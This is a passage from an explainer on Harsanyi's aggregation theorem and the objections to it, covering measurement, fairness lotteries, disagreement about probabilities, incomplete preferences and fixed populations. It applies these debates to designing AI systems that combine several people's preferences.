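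They say that they aim to answer Sen's criticism and that they have not established utilitarianism itself. They do show that the theorem is connected to classical utilitarianism. Whether it supports that view still depends on people's attitudes to risk, so Sen's doubt remains.

The weights also remain open, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge as a weakness. An observer who counts Sam's well-being three times and Ruth's once satisfies all their conditions.

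### Do gambles already supply a measure?

John Broome and Mathias Risse tried to answer Sen and Weymark by appealing to measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent things such as length and weight. Weymark had argued that a VNM utility function is only one of many ways to represent a ranking of lotteries. According to Weymark, Broome's basic reply is that the ranking does not completely describe someone's preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The theory also has an operation that combines two lotteries into a third, and Broome thinks this operation makes utility cardinal.

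Measuring utility is like measuring length. If we can only order rods from shortest to longest, it means nothing to call one rod twice as long as another. But if we can also lay rods end to end, and their numbers must add up when we do, the ratios become meaningful. Similarly, if the utility of an even mixture of two lotteries must be the average of their utilities, we have to use a VNM scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat Broome's image of a pair of scales. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, then a banana and a coconut in one pan balance two apples in the other.

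The added premise is that a good scale must represent mixing by averaging. We can question even the matching premise for rods, that a good scale must represent joining by adding. We could give rods of length 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 2, 4 and 8, and multiply the numbers when we join rods. Joining the first two then gives 2 × 4 = 8, which is the number for a rod of length 3. Similarly, we can use squared VNM utilities for lotteries. If two lotteries have squared utilities of 1 and 9, we find the number for an even mixture by taking the square roots, averaging them and squaring the result, which gives 4. This is inconvenient, but it represents mixing as accurately as a VNM scale does.

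In an earlier version of his article, Weymark argued that the criticism he shared with Sen still applies when the theory includes the mixing operation. In the published version (2005), he concedes more to Broome and Risse but denies that their proposal gives a normatively compelling justification for cardinal utility. That denial seems right, since the utilities that make the arithmetic of lotteries simplest need not measure how good people's lives are.

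According to Weymark, another of Broome's proposals adds a relation of strength of preference to the expected utility axioms. This relation compares, for example, how strongly Ruth prefers the park to the library with how strongly she prefers the library to the pool. If these comparisons always match her choices between gambles, VNM utility measures the strength of her preferences. But that match is a further premise, much like the axiom that Fleurbaey and Mongin thought was too close to the conclusion.

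### A single ranking of lives

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, assume comparisons between people from the start. A person's welfare state includes everything relevant to how well off that person is, and a prospect is a list of possible welfare states with their probabilities. The paper assumes a single ranking of prospects that applies to everyone, so it can place Ruth's prospect above Sam's. The ranking might reflect the preferences that fully informed and rational people would share, objective facts about well-being, one planner's judgment or a social consensus.

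They then impose three conditions on society's ranking of lotteries:

- **Anteriority.** If each person faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- **Reduction to Prospects.** If two lotteries both guarantee that everyone will be equally well off, society ranks them in the same way as the prospects they give each person.
- **Two-Stage Anonymity.** If a lottery has two branches, exchanging people's positions in one branch does not make the lottery better or worse.

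We can see how these conditions work together by returning to the choice between E, where Ruth and Sam both have 4, and U, where Ruth has 9 and Sam has 0. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that U is exactly as good as a coin toss that decides which of them gets the 9. Anteriority implies that this toss is as good as one in which both get 9 or both get 0, because each person has an even chance of 9 or 0 in both tosses. Reduction to Prospects implies that the second toss is better than E exactly when an even chance of 9 or 0 is better for a person than a certain 4.

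The same steps work for any number of people. Society must prefer whichever lottery would be better for someone with an equal chance of being each of its members. Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem uses the same test, but here we can justify it without imagining an observer.

The argument does not assume expected utility theory, so the ranking of prospects can leave some pairs unranked, treat some welfare states as infinitely better than others, or violate the independence axiom. If the ranking does satisfy expected utility theory, society ranks lotteries by their expected total utility, as Harsanyi said.

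Other rankings lead to quite different social policies. Suppose we compare two prospects by finding the worst level of welfare that they give different probabilities, and prefer the prospect that makes it less likely. Society then gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, and considers the next worst off only to break ties. McCarthy and colleagues call every social ranking that satisfies their three conditions "quasi utilitarian", but recommend reserving "utilitarian" for those that satisfy independence.

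A stronger Pareto condition excludes the rankings that violate independence. Suppose prospect P is better than P′, but an even chance of P or Q is worse than an even chance of P′ or Q. Let Sam have Q, and compare giving Ruth P with giving her P′. Strong Pareto favors P, which is better for Ruth and makes no difference to Sam. But someone with an equal chance of being either of them is better off if Ruth has P′. Society cannot satisfy both requirements, so the ranking of prospects must not violate independence in this way. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a version of strong Pareto designed for incomplete rankings, together with Two-Stage Anonymity, is enough to derive expected total utility. (The utilities may have several components instead of being single numbers.)

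People who care about fairness will find the three conditions hard to accept. Under Two-Stage Anonymity, tossing a coin to decide whether Ruth or Sam gets the 9 is no better than giving it to Ruth. Under Anteriority, a toss that is certain to leave one of them with nothing is no worse than a toss that gives them both the same amount.

McCarthy and colleagues take no side on Sen's objection. They observe that if he and Weymark are right, classical utilitarians don't seem to be committed to expected utility theory. They also acknowledge that Harsanyi's original theorem can apply where theirs cannot, for example when people have conflicting views about welfare and a planner wants to avoid controversial comparisons.

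### Impartiality and risk neutrality

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk divide what is missing from the proof into two premises. Following Broome, they apply Harsanyi's theorem to what is good for people instead of what people prefer. They then consider the case where well-being comes in definite amounts that we can compare between people.

The Principle of Impartiality holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. So an outcome with Ruth at 9 and Sam at 4 is as good as one with Ruth at 4 and Sam at 9. Write R and S for the functions that convert Ruth's and Sam's well-being into the utilities in Harsanyi's sum, with the weights built in. Then

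R(9) + S(4) = R(4) + S(9),

and therefore R(9) − R(4) = S(9) − S(4). The same is true of any two levels, so a rise from one level to another counts equally whoever gets it. This premise does not require us to measure amounts of well-being. We only have to recognize when two people are at the same level.

But the argument also implies that R and S differ only by a constant. The correct attitude to risks with well-being must then be the same for everybody, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find incredible. If Ruth is cautious about her well-being and Sam is bold, at least one of them is mistaken about which gambles are good for them. An AI that accepts both people's choices between gambles as they stand cannot satisfy the Principle of Impartiality along with Harsanyi's other premises.

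The other premise is Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which holds that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. Everyone's utility then rises in a straight line with well-being, and utilitarianism follows. The hypothesis also implies that an even chance of a well-being of 20 or 0 is as good for Ruth as a certain 10. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Broome that this is implausible at first sight.

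They suggest an indirect defense of risk neutrality. If everyone must have the same attitude to risk, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This argument is weak because a prioritarian can agree that there is one correct attitude but hold that it is cautious. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasize that, given Harsanyi's premises, the correct attitude to risk for one person must match the correct attitude to inequality between people. Anyone who thinks gains matter more when they go to the worse off will therefore see no reason to start from risk neutrality.

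We could test Bernoulli's Hypothesis if we could measure well-being without gambles. Besides the methods that Greaves considered, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe two from health economics. In a person trade-off, a state scores half as much as a good state if raising two people to it from a neutral state is as good as raising one person to the good state. This method assumes that we should add up well-being across people, so a utilitarian cannot use it to defend adding. In a time trade-off, a state scores half if two years in it are as good as one year in the good state. This assumes that the well-being in a life is the sum of the well-being in its years.

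A more general method ranks changes as well as outcomes. If exchanging the pool for the library is as good for Ruth as exchanging the library for the park, the library is halfway between the other two in value for her. The method requires no assumptions about other people or about time, but Ruth has to be able to compare the exchanges without thinking about gambles.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also present a theorem that does not involve risk. Marcus Fleming first proved it in 1952, and Harsanyi used it in 1955. Its main premise, Separability, is that when two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, everyone else's well-being does not affect which outcome is better. The theorem also requires a complete and transitive ranking, some continuity conditions and at least three people.

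To construct the scales, we choose a small gain for Ruth as the unit. We divide Sam's possible gains into steps, each morally as good as Ruth's small gain, and do the same for Tom. Then we use one of Sam's steps to divide up the rest of Ruth's gains. Separability ensures that the steps remain equally good whatever the others have, so we can compare two outcomes by counting the steps in each. But a prioritarian's ranking also satisfies Separability, and on that ranking a step contains less well-being when it goes to someone who is worse off. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the total number of steps measures total well-being.

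### Where the comparisons come from

Each of these arguments needs some way to compare Ruth's gain with Sam's, unless it concerns only one person's scale.

| Argument | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Mongin; d'Aspremont and Mongin | The utility numbers, which somebody has to put on a common scale before applying the rule |
| Fleurbaey and Mongin | The well-being numbers that the classical utilitarian adds up |
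| Broome and Risse | None, because mixing lotteries gives a scale for one person at a time |
| McCarthy and colleagues | The single ranking of prospects for everyone |
| Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, with Impartiality | Judgments that two people are equally well off |
| Fleming's theorem | The moral ranking, which determines which gains count as equal |

Mongin doubts that the assumption of comparability comes from any one premise. Broome had traced it to completeness, because a group that ranks every pair of options must rank pairs in which one option is better for Ruth and the other is better for Sam. Mongin thinks it also enters when the rule starts from people's utility functions and not just their preferences.

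Impartiality seems to require the least from designers. Suppose they judge that Ruth and Sam are equally well off without trees, and that Sam with trees and a bench would be as well off as Ruth with trees alone. If Sam's choices between gambles correctly reflect what is good for him, his gain from the trees alone counts for 0.8 of Ruth's, and the trees should go on her street. But if Sam would be much better off with trees and a bench than Ruth with trees alone, his gain could count for more than hers. The designers have to compare Ruth's and Sam's well-being in this way before they can apply the theorem.

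## Should people, groups and AI systems satisfy the theorem's premises?

Designers who have compared Ruth's well-being with Sam's may still dislike the ranking that Harsanyi's theorem gives. Since the proof is valid, they would have to reject one of its premises. Critics have found reasons to doubt each premise.

### Fair lotteries

Suppose a hospital has one kidney to transplant, and Ruth and Sam need it equally. The hospital's AI ranks giving it to Ruth and giving it to Sam as equally good. If the AI is VNM-rational, it must also rank tossing a coin for the kidney as no better than giving it to Ruth.

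The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's article. If Ruth is given the kidney outright, Sam has no chance of getting it, whereas a coin toss would give him a chance. Diamond was willing to accept expected utility theory for individuals but not for society, because he thought society could reasonably care about how it makes a choice as well as about the result.

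A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives the same example with six people and a slice of pie, then supposes that some of them like pie more than others. If their utilities are measured on a shared scale, an equally weighted sum is now highest when the slice goes to whoever likes pie most, and rolling a die is strictly worse. Anyone who still wants to roll the die must be willing to lose some utility for the sake of fairness.

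Scoring each option by x + y + xy does what Diamond wants, where x and y are Ruth's and Sam's expected utilities, with 1 for getting the kidney and 0 for not getting it. Giving the kidney to either of them scores 1, and the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. The score rises whenever either person's expected utility rises, so the rule ranks one option above another whenever both people prefer it. Of the theorem's premises, the rule violates only the independence axiom.

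Under this rule, the AI may never act on the result of the coin toss. Suppose Ruth wins. If the AI scores its options again, giving her the kidney scores 1 and another toss scores 1.25, so it tosses again. Even if every toss has a 10% chance of ruining the kidney, which leaves each patient a 45% chance of getting it, another toss still scores about 1.10, so the AI keeps tossing until the kidney is ruined.

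Results like this help explain why Harsanyi would not make an exception for groups. In *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1974), he denied that welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", meaning the standards of expected utility theory. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he argued that these standards are inescapable for policy decisions.

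Diamond's supporters can answer that the AI should take into account the toss it has already held. Sam had his chance, so fairness doesn't require another one. But the AI then needs a rule about which past chances count. Ruth was partly lucky to be born into a family that could afford good doctors. If that kind of luck counts as a fair chance, a hospital could justify treating only the rich on the grounds that everybody had a chance of being born rich. The coin toss seems different because its purpose is to treat equal claims equally, and nobody arranges births for that purpose. But an AI given only people's probabilities and utilities cannot distinguish the two kinds of luck.

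A different reply keeps the independence axiom and treats fairness as part of the outcome. "Ruth gets the kidney after a toss" and "Ruth gets the kidney without a toss" are then different outcomes, and an AI that considers the first one better can be VNM-rational, prefer to toss, and have no reason to toss twice. But if the toss makes no difference to Ruth's utility or to Sam's, both are indifferent between the two outcomes, and the Pareto condition requires the AI to be indifferent too. The AI can therefore consider the first outcome better only if the unfairness of skipping the toss is bad for somebody.

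In *Weighing Goods*, Broome holds that unfairness is bad for the person treated unfairly. If being passed over without a toss lowers Sam's utility by 0.1, then giving Ruth the kidney outright has a total of 0.9 and the toss has a total of 1, so the toss is better by Harsanyi's own sum. This is probably the best way to reconcile Diamond's intuition with the theorem. It requires designers to count unfairness as a harm, which they might miss if they infer people's utilities from choices that affect only the person choosing.

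### The coin flip before the AI starts

Besides fairness, agents can want a lottery because it lets them agree on an AI instead of fighting. In the paperclip and staple example, each agent has a 30% chance of winning a fight, so neither will accept an AI that gives it a lower chance of getting what it wants. Both would accept any lottery that gives paperclips a probability between 30% and 70%. But an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities would choose such a lottery only by chance. With equal weights it is indifferent between paperclips, staples and every lottery over the two, and with any other weights it makes one of them for certain.

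Yudkowsky is credited with suggesting a coin flip to decide which utility function the AI will have. This removes the hospital's problem, because the resulting AI's utility function counts only paperclips or only staples, so it never has a reason to flip again. Once the coin has landed, though, the loser has a reason to stop the project, so both agents must already be unable to back out.

Commenters also discussed people who might do badly under an AI without knowing it in advance. One thought this was acceptable, since everyone could still benefit in expectation. Another answered that people would then study the design and try to shut the project down if they learned they would lose. The first commenter expected that a real AI would leave nobody worse off, but didn't want to guarantee this in the design, because the AI's behavior would then depend too much on how things stood beforehand.

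The coin flip can also miss compromises that both sides prefer. If the town flips a coin to decide whether its AI will have Ruth's utility function or Sam's, the AI will build either the park or the pool, although both residents would rather have the library than that gamble. A flip between two weighted sums can avoid this, but someone then has to choose the sums and the odds. One participant said the proposal seemed "too much of a hack" and asked for a general procedure that would recommend the flip in this case and give sensible results in others. Someone answered with the mailing-list proposal of 2011, in which the agents agree on what each can expect and then flip coins to decide which AI to build. The participant agreed that this technically works but found it unsatisfying because the agents still have to pick the lottery themselves.

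### Unanimity about gambles

Diamond's objection doesn't apply to the ex ante Pareto condition, but other egalitarians reject this condition and keep expected utility theory for the group. To compare the two positions, suppose Ruth and Sam need a drug and the AI has three options.

| | Ruth's chance | Sam's chance | Equal chances? | Equal results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug to Ruth | 100% | 0% | No | No |
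| Toss a coin for who gets it | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Toss a coin for whether both get it or neither does | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum makes all three options equally good. Someone who cares about ex ante equality (equality in people's prospects) prefers either toss to giving the drug to Ruth. Someone who cares about ex post equality (equality in how people end up) prefers the toss that treats them alike. This ex post preference violates Pareto indifference, because Ruth and Sam each have an even chance of the drug in both tosses. It is compatible with the independence axiom, because the AI can score each final result with a penalty for inequality and then average the scores. *Inequality and Uncertainty*, a law review article, connects this ex post approach with the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in Savage's theory.

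The egalitarian objection is more forceful when a gamble makes everyone better off in expectation. Suppose Ruth and Sam can either each have a utility of 0.46 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, but only because they don't yet know who will lose. An AI that is impartial between them faces no uncertainty about the overall pattern, because however the coin lands, one of them will end up with 0 and wish they had taken the 0.46.

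Harsanyi's defenders can reply that Ruth and Sam understand all this and still want the toss. The AI would be overruling both of them to prevent a pattern that neither objects to beforehand. If the choice comes up often, an AI that refuses every toss for the sake of equality will almost certainly leave both of them worse off. Over 1,000 independent tosses, if utilities add up across tosses, each person expects a total of 500, compared with 460 if the AI refuses, and has about one chance in 200 of ending up below 460.

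This reply works less well for a single gamble with a kidney or a life at stake, because there are no later gambles to offset a loss. Still, it is hard to reject the condition in every case. Suppose a painkiller would spare each of 100,000 residents a week of headaches but is certain to kill one of them, and nobody can know whom. Even if everyone would take it, an AI that gives absolute priority to whoever ends up worst off must forbid it, and must forbid most driving for the same reason. A more moderate egalitarian can allow the painkiller and still reject the toss for 1 and 0. This view is coherent and follows Harsanyi's advice to egalitarians to give up the Pareto condition.

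### Disagreement about probabilities

The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. But people who disagree about the facts, like Alice and Bob in the cake example, may both want an AI that settles a bet between them by giving more weight to whoever predicted better. Critch gives another example. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, both will agree that the AI should favor whoever turns out to be right. If they start with equal weights, Alice's weight becomes 4.5 times Bob's if the Horsemen appear, and Bob's becomes eight times Alice's if they don't.

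Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and placed it on a simulated frozen lake, where it could walk to either of two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed it would never slip, while the other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it had a 20% chance of slipping at each step.

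In the first trial, no steps could slip. The agent set off for goal 2 but turned toward goal 1 after eight successful steps. One principal believed each step was certain to succeed, while the other gave it a probability of 0.8, so eight successes in a row multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. In the second trial, steps could slip, and the first step did. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

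Desai and colleagues also calculated what the losing principal expected at each stage. In the trial without slips, the principal who wanted goal 2 remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected far less. A party in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the arrangement needs the same kind of commitment that a coin flip does. The arrangement is also harsh on people who are honestly mistaken. Someone who misjudges how ice behaves loses influence over where the agent goes, though their goal is no less important than before.

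AlexMennen thought that disagreements like these hardly matter for a Friendly AI, because it could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone else, and the Pareto condition could apply to what people would want if they shared its estimates. In the cake example, suppose the robot knows that red and green are equally likely. Giving the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green is then worth 15 to each of them, while splitting it is worth 20 to each. Their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30 under any shared probability, compared with 40 for the split, so they both preferred the bet only because at least one of them had the probability wrong.

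Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that society need not respect agreement of this kind. People can share a preference while disagreeing about the reasons for it, and he thinks the Pareto principle is too broad because it treats this as real agreement. On this view, Critch's result doesn't count against a fixed weighted sum, because the result depends on respecting a unanimity that we have good reason to ignore.

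The person who had raised the problem with AlexMennen wasn't sure, and thought it depended on what prior probabilities are and whether people ought to share them. Another commenter thought that "accurate probability estimate" hardly makes sense outside cases like dice. Also, if Alice and Bob don't trust the robot's estimates, being told that they would prefer the split if they knew better may not persuade them to build the robot. Critch was studying how rival nations might agree to share an AI, and for that purpose their actual beliefs matter, even if mistaken. But he also assumes that the parties already know each other's opinions and have chosen not to revise their own, which he says is unrealistic when one has seen evidence that the other hasn't.

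An AI that must combine people's probabilities instead of replacing them has few options if it must also respect every unanimous preference exactly. Mongin proved in 1998 that when people's tastes and probabilities are varied enough, the group has to adopt one person's tastes and one person's probabilities. Nascimento shows that if people's tastes are nearly the same, the group can use an average of their probabilities and still come close to respecting every unanimous preference.

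### People who cannot rank every option

A commenter on AlexMennen's post said that humans are not VNM-rational. Someone replied that only VNM-rational agents have coherent preferences, so we have to treat people as if they had VNM utilities that their decisions reflect imperfectly. Another commenter objected that preferences can be coherent without satisfying all the axioms, although they "just don't mix well with probabilities". People who share Diamond's view are an example. If Ruth herself prefers a fair toss to either of its results, she violates independence. Unless we count fairness as part of the outcomes, she then has no VNM utility function for the AI to add up.

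Many people also violate completeness, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued with their example of a choice between music and medicine. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) add that even someone with complete preferences may have revealed only part of them. An AI that learns about people from limited evidence will often know only part of their preferences.

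A set of utility functions, instead of a single one, can represent an undecided person. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another only when every function in the set agrees, and has no view when the functions disagree about which is better. Suppose Ruth cannot decide whether she cares more about the company she would find in the park or the quiet she would find in the library. Sam has no such doubts, and everyone would hate a flood.

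| | Park | Library | Pool | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, if company matters more | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Ruth, if quiet matters more | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sam | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum using company | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum using quiet | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1 | −2 |

The group may be undecided in the same way. Danan and colleagues prove that, given a technical condition, if the group adopts every preference its members all share, then each utility function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with no negative weights. Harsanyi's formula therefore largely holds, but designers must also choose which of Ruth's functions to use, as well as how much weight to give it. With equal weights, one choice leads to the park and the other to the library. Averaging her two functions makes the park tie with the pool.

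Danan and colleagues also allow the AI to remain undecided. If it keeps both sums and ranks one option above another only when the sums agree, it will avoid the flood but won't rank the three buildings. They also allow it to use one sum and rank everything, even though Ruth can't.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, think this gives the group too much freedom. If everyone in a town is torn between company and quiet in the same way, the town's AI could ignore quiet altogether and still satisfy the usual Pareto condition, even though it would be settling a question that every resident leaves open. They therefore propose a further condition, that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either.

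This applies when some people prefer the alternative and the rest have no view, a case in which the usual condition requires nothing. If every utility function in everyone's set ranks the same pair of outcomes the same way, as all of Ruth's and Sam's do with the library and the flood, then for every way of picking one function from each person, the group must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked.

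In the example, the AI therefore needs one utility function that combines company with Sam's preferences and another that combines quiet with them. A single function can do both only if it gives Ruth no weight. So unless the AI ignores her, it must be undecided about some lotteries, which violates completeness, so it isn't VNM-rational. Whether this is a good reason to build an undecided AI depends on what the AI does when it has no ranking. The town still has to decide what to do with the plot, and the AI could ask the residents, toss a coin or leave the plot empty. Kurata and Nakamura's condition doesn't determine which of these would be best.

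Danan and colleagues report that most attempts to relax Harsanyi's assumptions about preferences lead to impossibility results. For example, an impossibility can arise when people dislike gambles with unknown odds more than gambles with known odds, even if everyone has the same beliefs.

Nascimento proves that small violations of the Pareto conditions lead only to small errors. For example, the egalitarian AI that subtracted a tenth of the gap between Ruth's and Sam's utilities is close to maximizing a sum. With utilities between 0 and 1, its penalty is never more than 0.1, so its scores are always within 0.05 of the plain sum minus a constant.

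However, Nascimento's result still assumes that the people and the AI are exactly VNM-rational, so it doesn't cover cases where they are only approximately so. He mentions related work by McCarthy and colleagues, who found that under smoothness assumptions, a ranking can violate both independence and the Pareto condition and still resemble a weighted sum when options differ only slightly. The weights may then depend on people's starting expected utilities. For example, if an AI adds up the square roots of people's expected utilities, and Ruth has 9 and Sam has 1, a small gain for Sam counts three times as much as the same gain for Ruth. If they both have 4, their gains count equally. This resemblance therefore doesn't provide the single set of weights for every comparison that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

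### A fixed list of people

Harsanyi's premises also assume a fixed population. AlexMennen's commenters pointed out that without this assumption, people would have a reason to change who is counted. When the town had trees for only one street, Ruth's street won by 1 to 0.8. If Sam has a child who shares his preferences and the AI counts everyone alive, Sam's street wins by 1.6 to 1. AlexMennen noted that the AI might also have a reason to create, remove or alter people, since it could raise its total by serving people who are easier to please.

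A fixed list removes this incentive once the date has passed, but someone has to decide who is on it. One commenter imagined a future in which most of humanity has died and only amoral people survive, and would not want the AI to follow the survivors even if they all agreed. AlexMennen considered counting only the people who had worked on or supported the project, but thought this would be a terrible way to motivate anyone. Another commenter suggested counting everybody who has ever lived, in the hope that people who once defended slavery would change their minds on reflection.

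People who arrive later would then have no weight of their own. A commenter replied that this need not be a problem, because the AI could give future people whatever we would want for them if we were perfectly wise and knew their values and circumstances. But this protects future people only as far as the people on the list care about them, which Harsanyi's premises don't require.

One participant also proposed that the AI give less weight to people who kill or have children to gain influence, but called this a "dumb solution" because they didn't know how to define justice precisely enough for an AI to apply it. Another participant pointed out that democracies have the same weakness, since a party could in principle win elections by killing its opponents or having more children, and that this isn't a decisive argument against democracy. But voters can correct a bad result at the next election,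 whereas an AI with a fixed list of people would keep serving their preferences after they had died.
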